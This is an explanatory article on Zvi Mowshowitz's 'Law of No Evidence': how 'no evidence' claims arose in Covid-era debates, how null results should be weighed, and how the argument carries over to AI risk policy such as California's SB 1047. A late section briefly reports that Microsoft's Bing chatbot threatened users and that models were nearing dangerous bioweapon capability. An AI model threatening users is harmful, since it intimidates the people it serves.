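# Zvi Mowshowitz's Law of No Evidence and claims that there is no evidence of AI risk

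## Where the law came from and what it says

The Law of No Evidence is a rule of thumb about public argument, proposed by the American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in May 2021: "Any claim that there is 'no evidence' of something is evidence of bullshit." He had in mind the officials, scientists and journalists who kept using the phrase during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the law concerns what a listener may infer from their choice of words. Mowshowitz and others have since applied it to arguments over artificial intelligence, where "there is no evidence" is a common reply to warnings that AI systems could do great harm.

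Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. In 2021 he published a long weekly post there on the pandemic, with case counts, predictions for the following week and news commentary. AI later became his main subject.

### The vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021 two American health agencies, the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine while they investigated six cases of a rare kind of blood clot. They lifted the pause ten days later, when vaccination was already slumping. According to The Atlantic's *What's behind the vaccine slowdown?* (2021), the average number of people getting a first or single dose peaked on the day of the announcement, then fell by almost half.

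Many critics blamed the pause for the slump in vaccinations, but the COVID States Project, a survey consortium of several universities, disagreed. It had questioned 18,750 people between 1 and 26 April, and after the pause it went back to 1,143 of them, according to Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021). The project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* (May 2021) reported "no evidence that the pause affected vaccine intentions". The researchers thought vaccinations had slumped because the country had nearly run out of people who were eager for a shot.

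Mowshowitz was probably responding to this survey in his post of 13 May. He first objected that the researchers had in effect compared April with a world without a clot scare, when the useful comparison was with a world where regulators announced the clots but let vaccination continue.

He proposed the law immediately after this remark. He reasoned that if there really were no evidence for a claim, nobody would need to say so. People use the phrase, he argued, when evidence exists and they want to exclude it from consideration, usually because it did not come from a formal study. He viewed "no evidence" with suspicion, as he did a government denial.

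He then cited the chart of daily vaccinations as evidence, writing that nobody could look at it and think the week after the pause continued the earlier trend. He had also been fielding worried questions about the pause, which by then took up a good part of every vaccine fact sheet he was advising on.

Mowshowitz uses "evidence" in the sense of Bayesian probability theory, which treats beliefs as probabilities that a person revises as observations come in. In that sense, an observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. It may be weak, and other evidence may outweigh it. For example, a slump in first doses that starts in the week of the pause is evidence that the pause frightened people. The slump could also have happened because fewer eager people were left to vaccinate, but that explanation gives less reason to expect it in that particular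 week.

Researchers writing up a survey usually mean something narrower. They mean that they looked for an effect and did not find a statistically significant one. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large (by convention, less than 5% of the time) if there were no real effect. Not finding one is called a null result, and the COVID States researchers reported theirs with the standard phrase, "we find no evidence that".

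The survey's null result was also evidence in the Bayesian sense, and it counted against Mowshowitz, who called the data "an important challenge to the claim that the pause mattered" and wrote that he would not have predicted them. He suggested two ways the pause could have mattered without showing up in the survey. The survey sorted people into broad groups (already vaccinated, enthusiastic, hesitant, resistant), so it would miss anyone who became less enthusiastic or more hesitant without changing groups. Or people may have told pollsters they were willing to be vaccinated and then kept putting it off. Neither explanation fully satisfied him, because he had come across people voicing new doubts, which a survey should have detected. He left open the possibility that the survey was flawed or that there was something he did not understand.

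### How the vaccine dispute came out

His guess about movement inside the groups has held up fairly well. In *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy*, Hsieh, Rak and colleagues (2022) used a Census Bureau survey conducted every two weeks from January to late April 2021. They found no significant change in the trend in the share of adults who were hesitant, but among people who were already hesitant, worries about the vaccines' safety and efficacy rose significantly. Jacobson (2021) found a similar pattern in the polls he compared for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence?*. In one series, overall reluctance fell from 40% in early April to 32% in early May. In another, among people not yet convinced they should get vaccinated right away, the share worried about serious side effects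 rose from 70% to 81% in a month.

Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, analyzed daily data from 56,193 unvaccinated people. The hesitant share of this group was rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then leveled off. Part of the rise occurred because eager people leave the unvaccinated group as soon as they get a shot. The overall figures show no jump when the pause began, and the researchers judged the pause unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination. Yet when they described the clot problem to unvaccinated respondents and asked directly, 43% said it made them less willing to take the other vaccines, which had no clot problem. Among those who distrusted the CDC, the figure was 64%.

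The evidence on doses actually given, rather than on what people told pollsters, is thinner and points both ways. Kohler (2022), in *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, an economics honors thesis at Stanford, modelled the American rollout the way economists model the spread of a new technology and estimated how it would have gone without the pause. He put the loss at 1.2 million first doses a week across all manufacturers, or 11 million fewer people vaccinated by mid-June. That is a very large effect, and it depends on the model being right about what would have happened without the pause. Vaccination was about to slow anyway. KFF (2021), a health policy organisation, found that the share of adults who had not had a shot but wanted one as soon as possible fell from 30% to 9% in a single month, because most of them had got it. The fall in doses also began a day before the pause,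 according to MassCPR's *The number of Americans getting vaccinated is on the decline*.

In *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, published by PLOS, Hilda Bastian reviewed 12 studies of this pause and the similar European pauses of the AstraZeneca vaccine. She asked whether the pauses had made people more hesitant about Covid vaccines in general, and so lowered vaccination, and concluded "apparently not much, if at all". Only one of the 12 studies measured vaccinations instead of opinions. It compared nine European countries that suspended AstraZeneca with 19 that did not, and found a non-significant drop of less than 1%.

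Mowshowitz may well have been wrong about the question that led him to the law, or at least have overestimated the pause's effect. Surveys found that the pause had little effect on overall willingness to be vaccinated, and nobody has settled how many doses it prevented in the United States. But there was evidence for his view in May 2021, and a reader who took "no evidence" literally would not have known that.

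### The reference post

In December 2021 the new Omicron variant of COVID-19 was spreading fast, and people wanted to know whether it caused milder illness than the earlier Delta variant. They were repeatedly told there was "no evidence" that it did. Mowshowitz noticed that somebody would look at one piece of data and correctly report that it did not show Omicron to be milder. Others would then turn this into the claim that Omicron definitely was not milder, and that anyone who speculated otherwise was irresponsible. He thought there was plenty of evidence, pointing in several directions, and that it would be a while before anyone could be sure. That month he wrote a second post setting out the law at length, meant as a page to link to whenever the phrase came up.

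The post begins with the charge that "no evidence" works as a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenger has gone. The bold claim here is "this is false". The modest one is that no peer-reviewed randomised controlled trial, an experiment that randomly assigns people to a treatment or a comparison group, has proved it true with a statistically significant result. The modest claim is true of nearly everything, but the listener takes away the bold one, and the speaker sounds more responsible than people who change their minds on whatever information they get.

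Mowshowitz then draws a comparison with criminal courts. A court excludes some facts, sometimes ones that everyone in the room knows to be true, and presumes innocence until the admissible facts prove guilt. He supports this approach when the state wants to imprison someone, because the state may abuse its power and it is better to let ten guilty people go than to imprison an innocent one. He thinks it is nonsense as a way to handle a pandemic under uncertainty or to make everyday decisions. The problem gets worse when influential people also decide which claim has to be proven, because they then require courtroom-level proof for whatever they dislike and treat what they prefer as the default.

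Mowshowitz adds that a detective often knows who committed a crime long before there is enough formal evidence for an arrest, and should act on that knowledge. A later acquittal does not change what the detective knows.

Mowshowitz grants that the phrase "no evidence" is lazy and makes for bad science reporting, but he denies that laziness is the main problem or that the mistake is honest. He calls the phrase a "systematic anti-epistemic superweapon", a tool that uses social standing to control what people may think, and he wants people who use it treated accordingly. He considers it a lie to say "no evidence" to mean "false". Several of his readers thought this went too far, and that most people who use the phrase are only confused or cautious.

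### Alexander's red flag

Mowshowitz was responding to a post from the same week by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In "The Phrase 'No Evidence' Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication", Alexander complained that journalists use the phrase for two opposite situations. As quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty Is as Hard as Breaking Any Other Addiction*, it can mean that a thing is "super plausible, and honestly very likely true", but nobody has checked yet. It can also mean that there is "hard-and-fast evidence that this is false", and a newspaper reader has no way to tell which meaning is intended.

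His best-known example is the parachute, which *The Trouble With 'No Evidence'*, by the blogger CAV (2021), picks out as a favourite. By the strict standard, one can claim there is "no evidence" that parachutes prevent deaths when people jump out of planes, because the claim has never been rigorously studied. The headline "no evidence that 45,000 people died of vaccine-related complications" was supposed to reassure readers, but it used a phrase that can also be applied to a claim that is plainly true.

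Alexander also suggested alternative wordings, using snake oil as an example. If nobody has investigated it, he would have writers say that there is no evidence either way about whether it works. If the world's doctors believe it is useless, he would have them write "Scientists: Snake Oil Doesn't Work". The second wording sounds less authoritative because it rests on the opinion of fallible people, and Alexander thought that was an improvement.

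People who know the law secondhand often summarize it as "'no evidence' just means nobody has studied it". That is much closer to Alexander's post, and the idea is older than either post. *"No evidence" as a Valley of Bad Rationality*, an essay from the same circle of blogs, retells a story from 2008. A man's relative had done well on chemotherapy, and the family wanted to know whether more would kill any remaining cancer. The doctor replied that there was no evidence it would help. The doctor could not see the difference between many studies finding no benefit and there being too few studies to tell.

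Mowshowitz's claim is about the speaker, and it does not depend on whether anyone has done a study. In both of his examples, researchers had looked into the question. The COVID States researchers had surveyed thousands of people about vaccination, and scientists were already comparing Omicron with Delta. He objected to the step from one null result to "no evidence" at all. *There is no No Evidence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the phrase might reveal the speaker's motives, because people only bother to say it when there is some apparent evidence they would like to dismiss. The post also describes a better habit, using the example of an epidemiologist who dropped the phrase after some prodding on Twitter. The epidemiologist wrote instead that no American cases had yet been found matching certain strains of the virus, and explained why the strains might be in the country anyway.

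A test came the day after Alexander's post, when the Financial Times ran a story that used the phrase "no evidence" about Omicron being milder than Delta. The story also mentioned the hopes of some experts "based on reports from medics in South Africa", and a reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that such reports are evidence. Alexander discussed the story, which was based on a single study with a null result, in Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had put the chance that Omicron was less lethal at 72%. They lowered it to 63% after the study, but the figure soon recovered and rose to 80%. They had treated the study as modest evidence on one side of an open question. Omicron did prove milder than Delta per infection, though it infected so many people that it still put great pressure on hospitals.

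## When missing evidence counts against a claim, and when it does not

Mowshowitz's law seems to conflict with a principle that many of his readers already knew. In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that failing to find evidence for something always makes it less likely, if only slightly. If so, saying "there is no evidence" would seem to give a fair reason for doubt. The day after Mowshowitz proposed the law, the LessWrong post *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* compared the two and concluded that both are correct.

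Yudkowsky's principle and the Law of No Evidence can both be correct, because the principle is about what people observed or failed to observe, while the law is about a sentence somebody chose to say. Suppose hikers have crossed a forest for fifty years without meeting a bear. Their experience counts against there being bears. If a torn tent then turns up and a spokesman for the forest announces that there is "no evidence of bears", his announcement is a new observation, and it raises the question of why he put it that way.

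Yudkowsky took his main example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. At a congressional hearing in February 1942, a questioner pointed out to the California politician Earl Warren that Japanese Americans had so far committed no sabotage. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" because he thought it showed that a hidden network was waiting to strike all at once. Yudkowsky grants that such a network might hold back. But a lack of sabotage would be even more likely if there were no network, so it should have made Warren less worried.

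Before you look for a sign that something exists, your probability that it exists is a weighted average of the probability you would hold if you found the sign and the probability you would hold if you didn't. So if finding the sign would raise your probability, not finding it must lower it. Sabotage would have strengthened Warren's belief in a network, so the absence of sabotage could not strengthen it too.

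Some readers of the essay defended Warren by distinguishing three possibilities: no saboteurs, scattered sympathisers, or a disciplined organisation. They argued that the absence of sabotage favours a disciplined organisation over scattered sympathisers. This is true and consistent with the proof. The absence of sabotage makes it less likely that there are any saboteurs, but more likely that any who do exist are patient.

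### How much a null result should count

The size of the drop depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability, makes this exact. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, write it in terms of odds, where a probability of 20% becomes odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25:

$$\frac{P(H \mid e)}{P(\text{not } H \mid e)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(e \mid H)}{P(e \mid \text{not } H)}$$

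Here H is the claim and e is the new observation. The term on the left is the odds of the claim after the observation. The first term on the right is the prior odds, which are the odds before the observation. The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

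For a null result, two properties of the study determine the ratio. Its statistical power is the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Its false-positive rate is the chance that it would report an effect when there is none. A real effect therefore produces a null result with probability 1 − power, and a non-existent one does so with probability 1 − false-positive rate:

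$$\text{likelihood ratio of a null result} = \frac{1 - \text{power}}{1 - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new drug damages the liver, and that researchers test it with the usual false-positive rate of 5% and find no evidence of damage.

| Search | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Study with 95% power | 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.05 | 1.3% |
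| Study with 80% power | 0.20 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21 | 5.0% |
| Study with 30% power | 0.70 / 0.95 ≈ 0.74 | 15.6% |
| No study | 1 | 20% |

A newspaper could print "no evidence that the drug harms the liver" in all four cases. A patient can more or less stop worrying after the study with 95% power, but should stay almost as worried after the one with 30% power.

Null results from weak studies add up. Three independent ones at 30% power would bring the probability down to about 9%, and about ten would match the single study with 95% power. Power also depends on the size of the effect. The same trial might have a 95% chance of detecting severe liver damage but only a 30% chance of detecting mild damage, so a null result would nearly rule out severe damage but be only weak evidence against mild damage.

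The data scientist Allen Downey gives an extreme case in *Absence of Evidence*. People have explored most of the world's land, and he estimates a 99% chance that they would have found unicorns by now if any existed. Finding none is then 100 times as likely if unicorns don't exist as if they do. In his much weaker, realistic case, The Economist looked across countries for a link between the spread of smartphones and social media and the rates of suicide and self-harm among the young, and found none. Downey counts this as evidence against the idea that social media is a major cause, though perhaps not strong evidence, because the comparison could have failed to show a link for other reasons.

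At the other extreme is the philosopher Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, orbiting the Sun and too small to see from Earth. Nobody would detect it whether or not it was there. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the lack of sightings is no reason to change one's mind. (It was very improbable to begin with, which is why nobody believes in it.)

Most real searches fall between the unicorn and teapot examples. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) use the example of asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming and hearing that he hasn't said he isn't. This is no evidence that he is coming if nobody has replied yet, but if everyone has replied, it means he is. In between, your confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies. Logic textbooks have long listed this kind of reasoning as a fallacy, the "argument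 from ignorance". In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue that some versions are legitimate, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than invalid.

The Metaculus forecasters described earlier made this kind of adjustment when the null result on Omicron came out. Astral Codex Ten reported that their forecast fell from 72% to 63%, which in odds is a drop from 2.57 to 1.70. If the study was the only news that moved them, the likelihood ratio is 1.70/2.57, or about 0.66, so in effect they treated the null result as about two-thirds as likely if Omicron was milder as if it wasn't. That is the right reaction to a study with a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of about 37%. The forecast later rose to 80%, so what they learned next outweighed the study.

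A low probability also doesn't settle what to do. The physician R. Scott Braithwaite made this point about medicine in *EBM's Six Dangerous Words* (2013), an essay on the phrase "there is no evidence to suggest" (EBM is evidence-based medicine). If a treatment is risky or expensive, it makes sense to wait until someone has shown that it works. If it is cheap and harmless, and experience suggests that it helps, it can make sense to go ahead without a trial, as people do when they look both ways before crossing the street.

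Eight years before Alexander, Braithwaite made much the same complaint, calling the phrase "ambiguous while seeming precise". He counted one more meaning, that the decision is a close call and depends on the patient. For unsettled questions, he offered one wording for doctors who don't know what is best and another for doctors whose experience suggests an answer.

### What the choice of words suggests

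The same rule applies when the claim is "this person is trying to mislead me" and the observation is that the person said "no evidence". The likelihood ratio is how often misleading speakers use the phrase, divided by how often informative speakers use it. The Law of No Evidence holds only if that ratio is above 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one speaker in five is misleading. If misleading speakers use the phrase "no evidence" three times as often as informative ones, hearing it should raise your suspicion from 20% to 43%. If they use it only 1.2 times as often, your suspicion should rise to 23%, which hardly justifies calling the pattern a law.

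There is a decent argument that the ratio is above 1. A speaker who knows of a thorough search that found nothing can say so, which is more convincing than "no evidence", so a speaker who uses the weaker phrase may have nothing better. Young and colleagues studied a similar inference, from a speaker's silence, by having 325 British adults read short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Participants tended to conclude that whatever the politician would have liked to say was false. They were more confident when the politician was the finance minister, who would know, and when the question came up in Parliament, where participants had been told that lying was illegal. A politician who wants to say something false but doesn't dare can avoid the lie by keeping quiet, or by saying "no evidence".

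Brown and de Barra (2023) give an example in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*. In April 2020, when some governments were considering "immunity passports", the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered from Covid and had antibodies were protected from catching it again. The wording let the WHO suggest that immunity was doubtful without predicting anything. Brown and de Barra list this among practices that may fall short of honesty, but they are cautious about attributing intent, which is hard to establish for a person and harder for an institution.

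However, "no evidence" is a standard phrase in research write-ups, as in the COVID States survey, and when nearly everyone in a field uses a phrase, readers can infer little about any one writer from it. The phrase can also be shorthand for a very strong result. Buts, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemologies of evidence-based medicine*, counted 229 uses of it in a collection of 3,476 online texts. One was a blogger's statement that there is no evidence of a link between vaccines and autism. The blogger was right, because researchers have looked for that link repeatedly in very large studies and not found it. A reader who applied the law mechanically would have wrongly become more suspicious of the blogger.

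Nobody appears to have measured the ratio of honest to misleading uses. Buts and colleagues did not sort the 229 uses this way, and neither did Braithwaite, who found 3,055 uses of his six-word phrase in the medical database MEDLINE. The closest research is about the related mistake of reading a null result as proof that there is no effect. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) checked 599 psychology articles that discussed a null result of their own. It estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles make the mistake, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly raise the possibility that the effect exists and the study missed it.

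Those figures are probably somewhat high. The researchers counted soft wording such as "the groups were similar" as a mistake, and when an article had several relevant statements, they picked the most revealing one. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* accepted "similar" and put only 29% of 63 statements in the "no effect" category. Even so, the mistake is common among scientists writing for other scientists, and most of them presumably believe what they write. "No evidence" is therefore a weaker sign of bad faith than Mowshowitz supposed.

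### Objections to the law

Several LessWrong readers thought the law relied on a definition of "evidence" that few people share. They said that in ordinary speech the word means something like proof, evidence that would stand up in court, or at least evidence worth a reasonable person's attention, so somebody who says there is "no evidence" in that sense isn't lying. Others replied that there is no agreed point at which evidence becomes good enough to count, so the speaker gets to choose it. They added that the speaker could easily say "Nobody has shown me anything I find convincing," which is clearer and unobjectionable. The appeal to ordinary speech does answer the charge that the phrase is literally false, but it doesn't help a listener who needs to know whether anyone has looked for evidence.

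Another LessWrong post, *Heuristic*, offers such listeners a test that doesn't require probability theory. They replace "no evidence" with "no reason" and check whether the sentence still sounds true. There is arguably no evidence that holding on to the tail of a plane during takeoff is dangerous, since nobody has studied it, but there are obviously reasons to think so. The test works when common sense is reliable, but it is less useful for a question like whether vaccines cause autism, where, as one reader pointed out, you need the research to know the answer.

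One reader objected that "there is no evidence of Bigfoot" can be an honest report, because people have looked into the sightings and found nothing in them. This reader said that a vague shape in a snowstorm isn't evidence, and that people would make more claims if every claim counted as evidence merely because someone had made it. Other readers answered that sightings and footprints are evidence, though very weak. They would be worthless only if people reported them equally often whether or not Bigfoot existed.

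If hoaxers and excitable hikers would produce the same reports in a world without Bigfoot, the likelihood ratio is 1 and "no evidence" is true even in the Bayesian sense. If the reports are slightly more likely in a world with Bigfoot, the phrase is false, but the error hardly matters because the claim was so improbable to begin with. Even if the reports multiplied prior odds of one in a million by ten, the probability of Bigfoot would still be only about 1 in 100,000. The phrase does much more harm when the prior is 20%, as with the drug, and people hear "no evidence" as "no".

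Other readers disputed Mowshowitz's account of why people say there is "no evidence". Some thought that scientists and officials are competing to sound serious, or are afraid of going on record with a judgement that turns out wrong, while others thought they are confused. *“No evidence” as a Valley of Bad Rationality* explains how training can produce the confusion. A football fan who sees a player have another great game becomes a bit more confident that the player will win the season's award. A doctor who has taken one statistics course has learned to ignore any result that isn't statistically significant, and so may reason worse than the fan until he learns more.

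One reply is that the law is about "bullshit", which doesn't require a plot. In Brown and de Barra's philosophical sense, a bullshitter gives the impression of knowing something without caring whether it is true. An official who says "no evidence" to sound authoritative may well qualify. The half-trained doctor does not, since he believes what he says. So the law can hold even if the phrase is not a weapon built to control what people think, but the doctor is a counterexample to Mowshowitz's claim that the mistake is never honest.

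The reader who raised Bigfoot also worried that the law invites people to discuss a speaker's motives when they should be checking the speaker's facts. *Don't accuse your interlocutor of making arguments that aren't rooted in evidence*, a half-joking post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about people who demand evidence. Once you accuse someone of having no evidence, the two of you end up arguing about what counts as evidence, when it would have been quicker to say that the claim is wrong and why. The same advice applies to anyone tempted to answer "no evidence" by citing the law.

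Distrusting a speaker can also lead you to believe whatever they denied, which is a worse mistake. Suppose health officials must say whether a vaccine is causing some injury, and you would believe them if they said yes. If they instead say there is no evidence, and you become surer of the injury because you think they are hiding something, you are reasoning as Warren did in 1942. A yes and a denial cannot both make the injury more likely. At most, the law allows you to treat the denial as uninformative and keep the view you held before it.

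A LessWrong reader who later reviewed Mowshowitz's reference post thought it was important and had often used the law in replies on Twitter. The reader recommended the law for hostile settings, where institutions lie or mislead, and called it a weapon against the "dark arts". But the reader also said it was "not a tool meant to be used with your friends" and did not want to see it used on LessWrong. People who are trying to work something out together can ask each other what they mean by "no evidence" and expect an answer.

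## Whether AI rules should wait for demonstrated harm

In 2024, California's legislators considered regulating a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping somebody create a new pathogen or shut down an electric grid, and to take reasonable steps to reduce the danger if they found such an ability. Developers would also have had to publish and follow a safety plan. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Wiener's office, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

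### The case for evidence first

Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Because she wrote "little" rather than "no", the Law of No Evidence does not strictly apply to her claim. She thought the bill largely ignored other harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, for which she saw "ample evidence".

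She also objected that the bill relied on safety standards and tests that did not exist yet, so developers could face liability without any reliable way to find out whether a model was dangerous. She wanted the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

The Assembly then amended the bill, and Lofgren wrote again with her colleague Anna Eshoo. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still saw a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law, and thought the way to stop AI-designed weapons was to control the physical tools needed to make them. But they supported the bill's protections for whistleblowers and its new public reporting requirements, which they said would help clarify the models' "true risks".

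Newsom's veto message, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full with his own comments, is less of a demand to wait than its critics sometimes suggest. Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He said a California law might well be warranted but "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he complained that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He was asking for data on what the models can do and how fast they are improving, which a state could collect before anyone gets hurt. His main stated objection was that the bill covered only the most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data".

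The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed argument for requiring evidence first. They criticise estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI, which campaigners often cite to policymakers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On their view, a state that acts on a probability must be able to explain where the number came from. They then look for an explanation that might satisfy a sceptic.

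Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer predicts your chance of an accident from the record of similar drivers, called the reference class. People have proposed reference classes for human extinction from AI, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

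An estimate can also come from theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out a civilisation, though nobody has seen it happen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can calculate how big an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and there is no comparable model of either. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain. Even if they are right, their estimates don't cover whether people would lose control of it.

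The remaining option is to rely on people's judgment. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants tried to persuade one another, with money at stake, but few changed their minds.

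One might still trust whoever has the best track record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. So does G, except that G never goes below a floor ε of 1%. They differ in behaviour on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly, so G's average score is barely worse. The gap is about ε² under the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and about ε³ under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors. Luck makes scores vary much more than that. To tell F from G, you need enough forecasts, N, for the luck to average out:

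$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{N}} \ll \text{gap}, \qquad \text{so } N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = 10^8 \ \text{(logarithmic)} \quad \text{or} \quad N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^6} = 10^{12} \ \text{(Brier)}$$

Their conclusion that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events goes too far. The numbers are huge because F and G answer different questions, nearly all of them about events that are not rare. A forecaster who gave a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated one-in-a-million events would expect about five of them to happen and would almost certainly see none. But passing such a test would show little about how well someone forecasts AI extinction, which is unlike any event on the test.

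Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI research or forecasting, and under the logarithmic rule a forecaster gets an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens. They admit that the estimates could instead be too low, but hold that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. They think governments should reject limits on AI development and choose policies that help "even if the risk is negligible".

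Their case is weaker against SB 1047 than against a halt to AI development. Wiener did not rely on a probability of extinction, and his bill was about attacks that experts can study in parts, by testing how accurately a model answers questions about pathogens or power grids.

### The replies

Four days after Lofgren's letter, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the bill was not about "Terminator" scenarios, whatever one thinks of them. He cited press reports that national security experts had found the best models close to being dangerously skilled with biological weapons. One expert who had tested a model intensively said that such tools had improved from "absolute crap" to "quite good" within a year. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt expected models to soon be able to create novel pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named such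 weapons as a potential threat from their own models.

This is evidence in the Bayesian sense, since experts are more likely to sound alarmed after testing a dangerous model than a harmless one. But it was thin, because Wiener offered impressions and expectations and had no measurement of how much a model would help an attacker. Lofgren could defensibly call the evidence "little".

On the missing standards, he pointed to a federal draft and to promises the companies had already made, and argued that a legislature that waits for complete clarity will never pass anything. Four prominent academics had made a similar case on the day of Lofgren's letter, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), which called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation".

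A more fundamental reply is that the rules affect what evidence is available. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of proof can stop governments from getting the proof. Companies hold much of the relevant information and publish what suits them. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users after its release in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have a reason not to write such things down, because a plaintiff's lawyer can use an engineer's worried email in court, and standard legal advice warns them about this.

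Other gaps in the evidence would remain even if companies were candid. Researchers can easily check whether a chatbot insults a group of people, but subtle bias and effects on society are much harder to measure, so they get studied less. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during a launch, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings. Finally, the AI industry pays for much of the research on AI. Casper and colleagues compare this with tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies called for more research to delay regulation. They note that five of the seventeen academics behind a prominent call for "evidence-based AI policy" had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

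The tobacco comparison is a good reason to ask who is demanding evidence, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Tobacco companies were disputing a large body of research on people who had already fallen ill, whereas Lofgren was describing a field with few studies on either side.

People also disagree about which harms have been demonstrated. Lofgren treated discrimination by AI as a proven harm, but Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford technology center, saying there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of it.

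Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process regulation limits how they do it, as a nutrition labeling requirement does. A lack of information can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the process rule produces the missing information. They list fifteen such measures, including registering the most advanced models, commissioning independent risk assessments, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 the United States had fully implemented only one of the fifteen, a government AI safety institute.

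They expect two objections. The first is that paperwork is a burden, but the largest developers had already promised to do much of it. The second is that process rules might lead to stricter ones, but that would happen only if the information those rules produce persuades lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. Lofgren and Eshoo were close to this position when they supported the reporting and whistleblower provisions of SB 1047. The real dispute over the bill was about its substantive parts, which were the duty to reduce dangers and the liability for failing to do so.

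Scott Alexander's reply to the economist Tyler Cowen concerns belief more than law. In 2023 Cowen wrote that nobody could foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody had foreseen those of the printing press. He called extinction a "distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine, and concluded that "we should take the plunge". Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* says this argument commits the fallacy of concluding that AI will be fine because we have no idea what will happen.

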